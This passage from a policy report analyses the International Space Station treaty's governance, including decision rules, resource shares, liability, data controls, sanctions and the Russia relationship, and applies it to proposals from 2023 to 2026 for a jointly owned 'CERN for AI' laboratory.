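The 1998 treaty has five partners, because the European governments act collectively as one. Article 4 names the agencies that carry out each partner's obligations. NASA also signed four separate memoranda, subordinate to the treaty, with ESA, the Canadian and Russian space agencies and the government of Japan. Ferrazzani and Farand compare the structure to a hub and spokes, because the agencies' obligations to one another pass through NASA. Even the boards on which all five agencies sit are based on matching clauses in the four memoranda.

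Under Article 4, two agencies cannot change a third agency's rights without its written consent. For example, NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) lists Canada's share of the station's resources. NASA and ESA can rewrite a clause about their own liaison staff by themselves, but they cannot reduce Canada's share without the Canadian Space Agency's consent. An AI agreement built from bilateral memoranda would need a similar clause if, say, the host's agreement with one testing institute listed another institute's testing hours.

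The implementing arrangements are the lowest level of agreement. In December 1996 the negotiators agreed that NASA must be a party to every one of them, so that one agency could keep the detailed commitments consistent. The agencies later restricted the term to agreements that set out the details of an existing obligation under a memorandum. They have also made many agreements outside this definition, such as letters on joint experiments. Ferrazzani and Farand think it is unclear how far the treaty's rules apply to these, although the uncertainty has not caused any insoluble problems.

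The memoranda consistently use "will", which usually signals a non-binding text, but the partner governments generally accepted them as international agreements in their own right.

### Design and development

Article 7 divides management between the United States and the other partners. In the text published by the Government of Canada, the United States, acting through NASA, is responsible for overall programme management, fitting the parts into one system, overall safety requirements and planning the station's overall operation. Each other partner manages its own programme and supports NASA in those tasks. A partner may decide a design question alone if it concerns only that partner's own element and the agreed technical documents do not cover it.

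Under Article 8, each partner designs and develops the elements it provides. It has the most freedom inside its own module and the least where the module meets the rest of the station. A control board chaired by NASA is in charge of overall requirements, the order of assembly and the interfaces between elements. The board approves a specification for the whole station. NASA and ESA then sign a narrower specification for the European part, which must comply with the station-wide one, and ESA writes the detailed specifications for its own equipment. A partner planning a significant design change that could affect the others must notify them as early as it can, and they may ask for consultations.

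NASA also sets the station's overall safety requirements, working with the other agencies. Each agency writes its own detailed rules, which must "meet or exceed" the overall requirements. Each agency certifies its own elements, and NASA certifies the station as a whole. Partners at a shared AI site could handle security the same way, by setting a common minimum that every national standard must meet. They would then need to agree on who certifies the whole site.

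ESA can appeal against a decision by the control board's chair to a committee that NASA and ESA chair jointly, so NASA cannot decide the appeal alone. Until the two chairs settle it, ESA need not apply the decision to its own elements, but NASA may apply it to NASA's. This right dates from the first agreements. The earlier NASA–Japan memorandum, published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, gives it to Japan in almost the same words.

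### Operation and later additions

Article 10 makes each partner responsible for operating its own elements and keeping them in working order. The agencies must also develop common procedures for running the station safely and efficiently. The memoranda divide the planning into three stages:

- Each year, every agency submits plans for the use and upkeep of its share of the station, five years in advance. Two panels, each with one member per agency, combine these plans, and the Multilateral Coordination Board approves the result.
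- A NASA-led organisation with staff from the other agencies turns the approved plan into detailed lists of cargo, crew and experiments. It fixes the requirements for each period two years before the period starts.
- NASA's control centre coordinates daily operations with the Russian centre in Moscow, while each agency supports the elements it supplied.

An agency's plan for using the station is approved automatically if it stays within the agency's share and does not conflict with anyone else's plan, so most choices of experiment do not need a vote. Some restrictions still apply, for example to users from outside the partnership.

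The phases were bound to overlap, because under the 1998 schedule astronauts would live aboard permanently from January 1999 but assembly would continue until December 2003. The memoranda therefore divide authority by subject. The joint NASA–ESA committee handles design changes to the two agencies' elements even after full operation begins, and the operations boards decide how the partners use the station even during assembly. The same rule would suit an AI site, where the phases of successive models also overlap, because the partners would not have to agree on when development ended.

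Article 14 covers additions to the station. The partners intend it to grow, preferably with contributions from everyone, but their existing rights cover only the elements listed in the treaty's annex. No partner has an automatic right to share in a new module or a duty to help pay for it. The Multilateral Coordination Board first reviews any proposed addition and its effects on the other partners. A partner that wants to add something by itself must then notify the others and reach agreements with the United States and with any other partner whose module or transport system the addition would affect technically or operationally.

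The United States can therefore block any addition by another partner, whereas the others can object only if the addition affects their own equipment. An addition may not reduce a partner's existing rights without that partner's consent. But a partner could keep all its original rights and still see its relative position weaken as others expanded. This would matter much more at an AI site, where new chips could soon outnumber those listed in the original treaty.

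### When consensus fails

The Multilateral Coordination Board oversees operation and use. It has one representative from each agency, is chaired by NASA's representative, and aims to decide by consensus. Under the earlier memorandum between NASA and ESA (1988), the chair could make the decision if the board did not reach consensus in the required time. The chair could not alter rights that the memorandum specifically granted, but the clause gave a dissenting agency no right to delay acting on the decision while it objected.

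The 1998 memorandum keeps the chair's power and adds two limits. An agency that disputes a decision may decline to carry it out on its own elements while consultations continue. The chair also cannot decide issues that are "not primarily technical or programmatic in nature", including political ones. These go to consultations between the partners. The memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency gives two examples: outsiders' use of the station and whether a use is peaceful.

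If, for example, the board could not agree on new procedures for handling experimental data in all the laboratories, the NASA chair could adopt them and apply them in the American laboratory at once. ESA could leave the procedures in Columbus unchanged and take its objection to senior officials of the two agencies, then to the agency heads, and finally to the governments. The memorandum sets no deadline for these steps, and under the treaty unresolved disputes go to arbitration or mediation only if the partners concerned agree. A partner's right to hold off could therefore work as a veto, but only over its own modules.

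Emergencies follow a different rule. The agencies agree on contingency procedures in advance and consult one another about any emergency the procedures do not cover. If they cannot consult or reach consensus in time, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the crew and the station, but it must still follow a process the partners agreed on beforehand.

The panel that sets the standards for selecting, training and assigning crews has a rotating chair and makes all its decisions by consensus, and NASA has no casting vote. In 1987 the White House had wanted the United States to select the crew for each period and to keep the option of an all-American crew, so the partners won more on crews than on general operations.

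Both limits on the chair's power appeared in the agreements that brought in Russia, which supplied modules, crew vehicles and a control centre that the other partners could not easily replace. The timing suggests that Russia's bargaining power helped to secure the limits, although the European agency received the same protection.

### Europe's 51% and 8.3%

Under Article 9, a partner earns the right to use the station by supplying hardware. If it supplies a laboratory, it keeps the use of that laboratory, except for a fixed share that goes to the partners that supply infrastructure such as power and robotic arms. The memoranda allocate room for experiments separately from the resources needed to run them.

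Europe keeps 51% of the room for experiments in Columbus, NASA receives 46.7% and Canada 2.3%. NASA and ESA describe these shares as compensation for infrastructure, "taking into account NASA's role" in management and systems engineering. The United States therefore receives part of the European laboratory in return for leading the project. NASA gives up only 2.3% of its own laboratories, to Canada. Russia keeps all of its modules and, with some exceptions, the resources they produce, so its use of the station depends much less on NASA.

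Europe's share of resources is much smaller. The four partners other than Russia first set aside the power and crew time needed to keep their part of the station running. They then divide the remainder, and Europe receives 8.3%. If 30 kilowatts were left for experiments, Europe could use about 2.5 kilowatts. It could use that power in any module where it had room, because the allocation belongs to the partner rather than to its laboratory. ESA puts its share of crew time at about 13 hours a week.

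The 1988 memorandum had given Europe more. It reserved 20% of resources for NASA's equipment for external experiments and 3% for Canada, and divided the rest equally among three laboratories. Europe received half of the portion assigned to its own:

Europe's share in 1988 = ½ × (100% − 20% − 3%) ÷ 3 ≈ 12.8%

The same formula gave Japan 12.8% and left NASA with about 71.3%. The 1998 memorandum states the percentages without a formula.

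| Partner | Resources, 1988 | Resources, 1998 (excluding Russia's) | Room in Columbus, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.3% | 76.6% | 46.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | 12.8% | None |
| Europe | 12.8% | 8.3% | 51% |
| Canada | 3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Japan's share stayed the same while Europe's fell by about a third, although each still supplied one laboratory. The later shares evidently depended on bargaining as well as on the hardware supplied.

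Each of the four partners is responsible for the same percentage of their common operating costs as it receives of the resources, so Europe owes 8.3%. Europe's use of its Columbus laboratory, its share of the resources and its share of the common costs begin only once the partners have attached the laboratory and checked that it works. If a partner fails to meet its operating responsibilities, the others may discuss reducing its allocation.

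The percentage also applies to crew places. Under the 1998 memorandum, the planned crew was seven, with three places allocated to Russia. Europe's 8.3% of the other four places is enough to keep one European on board about a third of the time.

### Paying in modules and flights

Partners may barter or sell any part of their allocations on terms negotiated case by case. The treaty also calls for minimal payments between partners. A government could pay its share by giving contracts to its own industry instead of sending money to Washington. Wigbels counts the limit on payments, along with each partner's right to use its own compatible launch vehicles, among the key steps towards an agreement.

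In one such trade, NASA agreed to launch the Columbus laboratory on the space shuttle. In return, ESA agreed to provide Nodes 2 and 3, two connecting modules for the American part of the station, along with laboratory equipment and other goods and services. Europe could also offset its share of common operating costs by flying cargo on its own vehicles. Under the memorandum, the 51% of Columbus is what remains after the infrastructure partners take their shares and is separate from the launch trade, although ESA's public guide describes it as part of a barter for shuttle transport.

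Barter makes a fixed allocation more flexible because a partner with too little crew time can trade something else for more. But the terms depend on what the other side needs, and for years the shuttle was the only planned means of delivering Columbus. A state that joined an AI site could similarly trade test data or specialist staff for extra computing time, but it would be in a weak bargaining position if only the host had computing time to offer.

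### Coherence at the price of equality

The argument for a lead partner is that somebody must be able to decide quickly when the whole station is at stake. According to Wigbels, Japan's negotiators accepted this, remarking that "It's one big boat out there in space." NASA was the obvious choice because it was the largest contributor. It was also the only agency with a complete view of the commitments, since it had signed all of them.

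By the partners' own account, the arrangement has worked well. In 2013 Wigbels said the partners had almost always reached consensus, and a year later Ferrazzani and Farand described orderly decision-making "without a trace of dispute". All three worked for partner agencies, so they had reason to present the arrangement favourably. Consensus is also weak evidence that the partners had equal influence, as was true of Intelsat's unanimous votes.

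Ferrazzani and Farand are more critical of the lead role itself, which they think lets the United States impose technical and management specifications on the other partners, along with the costs of meeting them. The treaty does promise a "genuine partnership", a concept that came from the European negotiators, and it gave ESA much more control over its own programme than it had under Spacelab. But the treaty also ranks the contributions. American and Russian elements are the station's "foundation", while those of Europe and Japan "significantly enhance" it and Canada's are "essential".

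Because the partners depended on NASA, the programme's leader, for shuttle flights, the loss of *Columbia* in February 2003 slowed assembly and use of the station for almost three years and caused delays and extra costs for every partner. The station kept going because Russia, the second major supplier, carried crews and supplies on Soyuz and Progress vehicles until the shuttle flew again. NASA's authority over the whole programme could not have replaced the missing flights.

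The station's modular design made it easier to compromise between leadership and equality, because each partner can refuse a decision for its own part while the others continue. A large training run cannot be divided this way. Thousands of chips work on the same model at the same time, so a partner that withheld its chips could slow or stop the run for everyone. The partners at a jointly owned AI site would therefore have to choose between giving the lead partner a stronger final say and giving the others a veto over the entire run.

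## How the station partners handled different laws, secrets and rivalry, 1998 to 2026

The station partners had different criminal codes, patent systems and secrecy laws. The 1998 treaty mostly sets out which country's law applies to a particular module, person or document, and does little to harmonise those laws. Every country's own law stays in force for the transfer of technical data, the most sensitive matter.

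### Whose law applies in each module

In the mid-1980s the United States was ready to claim jurisdiction over the whole station, according to Ferrazzani and Farand. The other governments objected, and after months of talks the negotiators divided jurisdiction according to who supplied the hardware. Under Article 5, in the text published by the Government of Canada, each partner registers the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction and control over them. It also keeps jurisdiction over its own nationals aboard.

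The two rules can overlap. A Japanese astronaut working in Europe's Columbus module is under Japanese jurisdiction because of nationality and European jurisdiction because of location. The treaty has no general rule for choosing between them, only special rules for crimes and inventions.

The nationality rule was a last-minute addition, and Ferrazzani and Farand think it fits badly. Europe is one partner with many nationalities. Russia has flown visitors from the United States and from countries outside the partnership, and it is unclear on what legal basis it could control them. Any European government may apply its own law in Columbus, but only some have taken the legal steps to do so. In practice, ESA supervises its astronauts as their employer.

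Article 22 gives criminal jurisdiction first to the suspect's own country. If a Canadian astronaut deliberately damaged a Russian module, Russia could ask Canada for consultations. Russia could then prosecute if Canada agreed, or if Canada did not promise, normally within 90 days, to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Britain and West Germany had no such fallback when Khan took centrifuge secrets from the Netherlands. But Article 22 covers only misconduct in orbit, so it would not apply to a subcontractor's employee who copied drawings on the ground.

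Under Article 21, patent law treats work in a module as if it took place in the country that registered the module, so an invention made in Japan's laboratory counts as made in Japan, whoever made it. ESA notes that this does not decide who owns the invention, which depends largely on the user's contract, and that the inventor can apply for a patent in any country. Any European partner state may treat an invention made in Columbus as made on its territory. To prevent multiple lawsuits, a patent owner can recover damages only once for the same infringement in Columbus, and a licence enforceable in one of these states is valid in all of them.

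Secrecy laws could also have caused conflict, since some countries delay or block patent applications on security grounds. Article 21 bars a partner from using such a law to stop a foreign inventor from applying in another partner state, as long as the other state can also keep applications secret.

### Damage, disputes and departure

The partners' hardware is bolted together, so one partner's mistake can destroy another's property. In Article 16, they therefore agree to a cross-waiver of liability, a mutual promise not to claim for damage arising from the joint work. It covers injury, lost property and lost revenue, and each partner must write the same promise into its contracts with suppliers and users. If a Japanese cargo ship hit Europe's Columbus laboratory, Europe would pay for its own repairs and could not sue Japan or the ship's manufacturer.

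The waiver has five exceptions:

- damage caused by wilful misconduct
- claims by injured people or by the families of those killed
- intellectual property claims
- disputes between a partner and its own contractors or users
- damage that a partner has to bear because another partner failed to pass the waiver on to its contractors

A country outside the partnership could still claim under the 1972 Liability Convention if debris fell on it, and the partners would consult on how to split the payment. An AI agreement that copied this wording would cover a fire in the server hall. It might not cover stolen weights, because the victim could present the theft as an intellectual property claim, and it would not stop members of the public from suing over harm caused by a released model.

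The treaty limits the station to "peaceful purposes", but the partners never agreed on what that meant. Article 9 lets the partner that supplied a module decide whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. The governments confirmed this in letters exchanged on the days they signed the 1988 and 1998 treaties. However, a partner may not use this power to deny others the station's shared resources. Europe could keep an American military experiment out of its Columbus laboratory but could not cut off the power to the same experiment in an American laboratory.

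Article 23 lets any partner move other disagreements from the agencies to talks between governments, which the other side must accept promptly. If the requesting partner thinks the subject concerns all the partners, the United States must convene them. In 1988 Canada and the European governments exchanged letters confirming that they were willing to go to arbitration, but they did not renew those letters in 1998.

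A partner can leave under Article 28 with a year's notice and without giving a reason. Its memorandum with NASA lapses on the day it leaves, but the cross-waiver and the duties on liability and technical data continue. Canada has an extra duty because the treaty calls its contribution essential. If it leaves, it must make sure that the United States can go on using the Canadian equipment, and must hand over any drawings, software and spare parts the United States requests. In return, the United States must negotiate adequate compensation for any hardware it takes over. Two gaps in the treaty became important after 2022. It has no clause like Canada's for Russia, although Russian modules are part of the station's "foundation", and it has no procedure for suspending or expelling a partner.

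### Article 19 and the limits on technical data

Engineers cannot join two modules without exchanging information, but much of that information has military or commercial value. Article 19 therefore sorts technical data and goods by sensitivity.

| What is transferred | Basic rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Data for interfaces, integration and safety | Normally moves without restrictions | The sender may still mark detailed design, manufacturing and processing data and the related software |
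| Export-controlled data and goods | The sending agency marks them and states the conditions of use | For station work only; nobody beyond the receiving agency and its contractors may use them without written permission |
| Proprietary data | As for export-controlled data | The same limits, which also cover copying and disclosure |
| Classified data and goods | Both sides must agree to the transfer | The sender may require a security agreement, and the recipient must protect the material at least as well as the sender does |

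At the joint between Columbus and the American module next to it, for example, Europe needs to know the position of the bolts, the voltage of the power supply and the loads the joint can bear. NASA would normally provide all this without restrictions. Europe does not need to know how the American module was made, but if a safety question depended on a manufacturing detail, NASA could provide that detail with a marking that restricted its use.

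A transfer is required only if both sides consider it necessary, so the duty to share is narrower than it appears in the table. Transfers between companies are subject to national law, and the governments promise only their best efforts to process them quickly. Anything an agency sends to ESA counts as sent to all the European partner states and to ESA's station contractors, unless the sender specifies otherwise at the time. Recipients must pass the restrictions on to their subcontractors.

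The first paragraph of the article also contains a general exception under which no partner has to transfer data or goods "in contravention of its national laws or regulations." The treaty would have been very hard to conclude without it. The United States approved the treaty as an executive agreement, which does not need Senate consent. Ferrazzani and Farand explain that American negotiators therefore had to keep every provision consistent with existing US law. A duty that overrode export controls would have required new legislation from Congress. The exception probably also made it easier to admit Russia, since Washington could share the station without promising to share protected technology.

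The same words let national law block cooperation, including laws adopted after 1998. A partner can therefore tighten its export controls after signing and lawfully withhold data it used to share. Nobody has the power to review that decision, and the treaty provides no compensation, but a partner denied data can ask for consultations.

The arrangement suits a station because engineers can usually describe how two parts connect without describing the machinery behind the connection. In AI testing, safety information is harder to separate from sensitive details. A finding that a model can help design a weapon is safety data, but the details of the test may also reveal how to obtain that help. If a host could classify such findings or place them under export control, an exception like Article 19's would let it withhold the results its partners most needed. American limits on foreign access to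 AI models raise the same problem.

### Payments to Russia and exemptions from sanctions

Article 19 does not cover money, and US limits on payments caused an early conflict between national law and the station's needs. In 2000 Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which restricted US payments to the Russian space agency for station work because Russian organisations were helping Iran with missile technology. Three years later the loss of *Columbia* left the partners dependent on Russian spacecraft to carry crews.

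Congress loosened the restriction in 2005. The U.S. Senate's *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (2005) amended the 2000 law specifically for station payments. The original concern remained in the bill's findings, which quote an American intelligence report that Russian entities were still supplying missile-related goods in the second half of 2003.

The change became more important when the shuttle retired in 2011. NASA then had no crewed spacecraft of its own and paid Russia for seats until SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying crews in 2020, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). Article 12 of the treaty requires a partner that sells transport to offer it to the other partners on the same basis in comparable circumstances, but it does not limit the price. The flights continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

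Later sanctions laws exempted the station from the start. The U.S. Code's *Exception relating to activities of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* excludes all NASA activities from the sanctions on Russia that Congress passed in 2017. It also protects Russian supplies for space launches, unless the customer is the U.S. Department of Defense. The U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), in the version introduced in July, has an almost identical exemption, even though it provides for duties of up to 100% on goods from the largest buyers of Russian oil. In August the Senate added the bill's text to another bill, H.R. 5334, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. The president signed the act on 18 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 5334 Signed into Law* (2026), which gives it a longer title that also covers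 Iran.

### China outside the partnership

Congress made no such exception for China, and in April 2011 it passed the Wolf Amendment, which limited most direct cooperation between NASA and the Chinese space programme. *Mind the Gap* (Stover and Bukley, 2024) describes how China, barred from working with the US government, competed by building its own station, Tiangong. The first of its three modules reached orbit in 2021, and the station became fully operational in 2022.

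The amendment may have had less influence on China's decision than this sequence suggests, since China presented its initial plans for Tiangong in the same month that Congress acted. The station treaty had also long been closed to China, because only ESA member states can accede to it. A non-partner needs the consensus of all the partners to use any laboratory, and the agreement of the other partners to own equipment aboard. The amendment added a restriction on NASA itself. Because NASA is a party to every implementing arrangement, a law that binds only NASA can restrict what the whole partnership does.

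Excluding China could not restrict what the other partners did elsewhere. Article 2 leaves them free to cooperate with anyone on projects unrelated to the station, and by August 2023 China had signed framework agreements on Tiangong with ESA and with the Russian, French, German and Italian space agencies, among others. The exclusion protected American technology from direct exchanges with China, but it left the United States with no shared rules or inspection rights on Tiangong. An AI partnership that excluded China would likewise have no right to inspect Chinese facilities without a separate agreement.

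### The partnership after the invasion of Ukraine

The partnership continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Later that year, NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, agreed to swap seats without payment, with each launching one person from the other country. The American and Russian segments depend on each other, and at least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to operate them. With a mixed crew on every flight, both segments still have an operator if either country's spacecraft is grounded.

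The treaty has no end date and no article on closing the station, so each government decides separately how long to continue. The United States announced in 2021 that it would stay until 2030. Europe and Japan agreed in 2022 and Canada in 2023, but in 2023 the Russian government approved operations only until 2028, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030*. Russia accepted the later date in July 2026, when the heads of NASA and Roscosmos met at the Baikonur launch site. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that the two countries have also worked out a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030.

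Air leaks put more strain on the working relationship. Since 2019 air has been escaping from PrK, a tunnel between the Russian module Zvezda and a docking port. Portfolio's *Megálljt parancsolt az Egyesült Államok Oroszországnak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, puts the loss at about one kilogram a day in February 2024, double the earlier rate, and at 1.7 kilograms in April. The agencies could not agree on the cause: Roscosmos blamed metal fatigue from small vibrations, while NASA suspected a combination of causes, including pressure, residual stress and the properties of the material.

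In June 2026 two cosmonauts prepared to use a saw to reach a suspected leak. NASA thought the sawing could weaken the structure. *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* (Billings, 2026) reports that NASA ordered its astronauts to shelter in a docked Crew Dragon and prepare for a possible evacuation. Five of the seven people aboard took shelter, including a Russian who had arrived on the American ship. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead of sawing, and the crew returned to normal work.

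The repair was Russia's job, since the module was Russian. But the crew shares one atmosphere, and a bad repair in the Russian segment could have endangered everyone. NASA had the clearest authority over its own astronauts and used it to move them out of the way. Its influence over the repair itself is disputed. In October a Russian analyst cited sources saying NASA had pressed Roscosmos to close the tunnel permanently, and the head of Roscosmos denied that the tunnel would close. Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС* reports that a cargo ship then docked at a different module on 26 November, although it was Zvezda's turn. The change of port is consistent with the reports of a closure but does not prove them.

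The war has also made the partnership less open. NASA used to announce Russian cargo flights and broadcast them live, but before the November launch it would not confirm the date and referred journalists to Roscosmos. Defence24's *Mystery surrounds the Russian mission. A supply ship is already heading* (2026) suggests wartime secrecy may be the reason, after reports of Ukrainian drone attacks on another Russian launch site. NASA presumably knew the date, because it coordinates traffic at the station.

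By late 2026 even the 2030 end date was uncertain. In October a Russian deputy prime minister said that Russia was discussing with its partners whether to operate the station until 2032, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*. A bill described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act* would move the American limit to 30 September 2032. It would let NASA transfer its work and start bringing the station down once a commercial replacement had shown for a full year that it could take over. In *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), The Planetary Society expects the outgoing Congress to have little time for space policy, so the bill probably has to wait for the new Congress in January 2027. Two more years would be expensive, since NASA spends nearly $3 billion a year on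 the station, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

### Dependence or law?

A common view is that the partnership survived because the United States and Russia could not run the station without each other, and that the legal text mattered much less. Russian spacecraft raise the station's orbit, American solar arrays supply part of the Russian segment's power, and each segment needs its own trained operators.

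For these two partners, the evidence mostly supports that view. After the invasion, the treaty still let Russia leave on a year's notice and gave the other partners no procedure for expelling it. Congress repeatedly made exceptions in American law to meet the station's needs. It allowed payments to Russia when NASA needed Russian flights, and it exempted NASA from sanctions that hit other trade with Russia. The station did not depend on China, and the legal bar excluding China stayed in place.

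A lack of alternatives explains some of the same facts. Russia does not plan to launch the first module of its own station until 2028, and the American commercial stations are not ready. Even if their segments could be separated, Russia and the United States would lose their only permanent outpost by leaving now. If the connected hardware matters more, cooperation should last as long as the station does, but if the lack of alternatives matters more, Russia's commitment should weaken once its own station is working.

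Europe, Japan and Canada provide the best evidence that mutual dependence is not the whole explanation. They depend on the Americans and Russians for power, air and most transport, but the station could keep flying without the European or Japanese laboratory. If only dependence mattered, the two large partners should have been able to force concessions from the smaller ones. They did bargain hard, as the cut in Europe's share between 1988 and 1998 shows. Yet the smaller partners have since kept rights that neither large partner needed to respect for technical reasons, and all three committed themselves to 2030 before Russia did. The written allocations, and the rule that nobody can change an agency's rights without its consent, are probably a large part of the reason.

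Law also helped create the dependence. In the 1990s the governments decided to let Russia supply parts that the station could not fly without, and recorded this in the treaty and its memoranda. Ferrazzani and Farand say the legal framework was flexible enough to absorb major technical changes, especially in transport. Events after 2011 support this view, since the partners moved from the shuttle to paid Soyuz seats and then to seat swaps without rewriting the treaty.

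A single station is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. The partners' dependence on each other seems to better explain why the United States and Russia kept cooperating after 2022, while the legal text seems to better explain how five partners avoided constant quarrels over damage, patents and shares. Designers of a shared AI site could try to create similar dependence, for example by having one partner supply the chips and another the power. That dependence would be less durable than the station's, because a partner that had secretly copied the weights could leave and run the model on its own computers.

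## Proposals for a jointly owned AI laboratory, 2023 to 2026

Each International Space Station partner kept ownership of the modules it supplied. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a closer arrangement for AI, in which governments would jointly own an organisation that trains or studies frontier models. None of the proposals below is in force, but the more detailed ones specify votes and powers precisely enough to determine who would prevail in a dispute between partners.

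### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four idealised bodies that governments might create or build out of existing organisations, and listed the difficulties of each. Eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities wrote the paper.

| Model | Purpose | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
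| Commission on Frontier AI | Expert consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Little existing research, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Safety standards, help in applying them, perhaps monitoring | The IAEA, the UN's civil aviation body | Slow standard-setting, persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing or buying advanced AI and distributing it | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading technology that also has military uses |
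| AI Safety Project | Technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Access to models, drawing researchers away from developers |

Only the Collaborative and the Safety Project would need much infrastructure, and neither would have to train its own frontier models. The Collaborative could buy access from existing developers and might offer it as a reward to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. But this would require spreading powerful general-purpose technology widely. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states that are likely to misuse it, or admitting only states that already accept certain safety rules.

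The Safety Project would have its own chips and engineers but would negotiate with companies for access to their models. Companies would hesitate to grant it, since a visiting researcher might copy the weights or learn enough to rebuild the model. Ho and colleagues reply that much of the work does not require the most sensitive material. Researchers can develop tests through an interface, and those who study a model's internal workings need weights but can often use an older model. This is a good answer for research but a weaker one for oversight, because partners would learn little from an older model about the one a company is about to release.

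### What "CERN for AI" has meant

Most later proposals borrowed the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House describes CERN, founded in 1954, as both an international institution and a laboratory. Its member states fund equipment that most of them could not afford alone, and it has concentrated on fundamental science. An article in Science|Business, a research policy news service, emphasises CERN's legal basis, a binding convention that 12 countries drafted because none of them could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) notes that members commit to finance CERN for at least seven years before they can withdraw. Other countries can be associate members or observers.

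The CERN convention is an attractive template for a project that needs expensive machines and steady funding. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that an international project would raise fewer doubts about its legitimacy than a national or corporate one, especially if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region. But CERN mainly produces published physics, so its members rarely have to worry that one of them will leave with the results, and the convention offers little guidance on who should hold model weights.

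The label has also covered very different projects. A reply, drafted with the AI model Claude, in the LessWrong discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* reports a count by the Simon Institute, a Geneva policy organisation. The institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the name, with four meanings among them:

- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
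- an international institute that tests models
- a way to secure computing capacity for Europe
- a joint project to build frontier models

A centre that lends chips to university researchers raises few security questions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* criticises earlier proposals for this kind of narrow focus on AI in science and academia. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* is at the other extreme. It would put advanced development in one exclusive facility, with power to abort a training run that showed signs of danger, and ban such development everywhere else. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) would also centralise frontier training in one facility, but a separate international agency would supervise it.

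Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, lists some of the ways one "CERN for AI" could differ from another, such as whether it starts from scratch or builds on private industry, and whether it replaces other AI development or runs alongside it. He warns that different choices could lead to very different outcomes. The project's physical form is also undecided. A debate organised by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, included the question of whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or only a way of funding research together. Two governments could therefore both endorse a "CERN for AI" and disagree about whether to build a central facility.

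### A European joint undertaking

In a blueprint written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Petropoulos and colleagues propose a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that could eventually work on the world's most advanced systems. The founders would be the EU, the other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. In early 2025 the EU capped computing investment in one of its "AI factories" at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 leading chips, while private developers were building clusters of more than 100,000.

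The blueprint favours a joint undertaking over a treaty like CERN's, because a treaty would take years to conclude. A joint undertaking is a research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the existing Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for the EU's supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. A joint undertaking can take money from the EU, governments and companies, sell products and set its own salaries. The laboratory would need to set its own salaries to compete for researchers. EuroHPC, however, chose to follow restrictive hiring rules and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

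Under this choice, the EU's own treaty would serve as the umbrella treaty at the top of the agreement, and EU legislation would set up the institution. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could be full members with votes on its board, but they would have no vote on the legislation, which the EU could later amend. The blueprint calls for them to be equal partners, so they would probably need a separate agreement that protected their rights.

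During the design stage, a programme director has three months to refine a research plan with a panel of independent experts. The institution's leadership then decides whether to approve the programme and assigns it to one of two security tiers. Lower-tier programmes can run in universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier programmes, which might produce dangerous knowledge such as new methods of cyberattack, would almost always use in-house teams at a secure central site.

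Under the blueprint, an executive director would run daily work during development without political interference. The Scaling and Deployment Board, a group of independent experts outside the director's control, would propose any significant increase in the scale of training. The Member Representative Board, on which each country has one political representative, would have to approve it. The same two boards would handle the release of models. Votes could depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The blueprint doesn't specify how much additional compute counts as a significant increase, so the partners might first argue over whether a training run needs approval.

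Access to a model would depend on how dangerous it was. The institution would publish the weights of its early models. Once models became too risky to publish, it would license their weights to approved companies in return for funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and answer queries on its own servers. Full members would have access to upper-tier models. Partial members would pay less and have no votes, and they would be limited to less sensitive research and products that ran in the cloud.

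Two internal documents would deal with rapid change. One would set the security measures for each level of capability, and the other would specify which new checks on the institution apply once AI reaches a given threshold. The member states' board would approve both, so it could update them without new EU legislation. The board could also suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to technology or expel it for a serious breach, powers that the station partners do not have over one another.

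The EU has taken up only part of the idea. In its *RAISE the bar submission*, the Centre for Future Generations says RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, could be a version of the "research hub part" of its plan if the EU designs it properly. The Science|Business article accuses the European Commission of "playing with words".

### A laboratory built for containment

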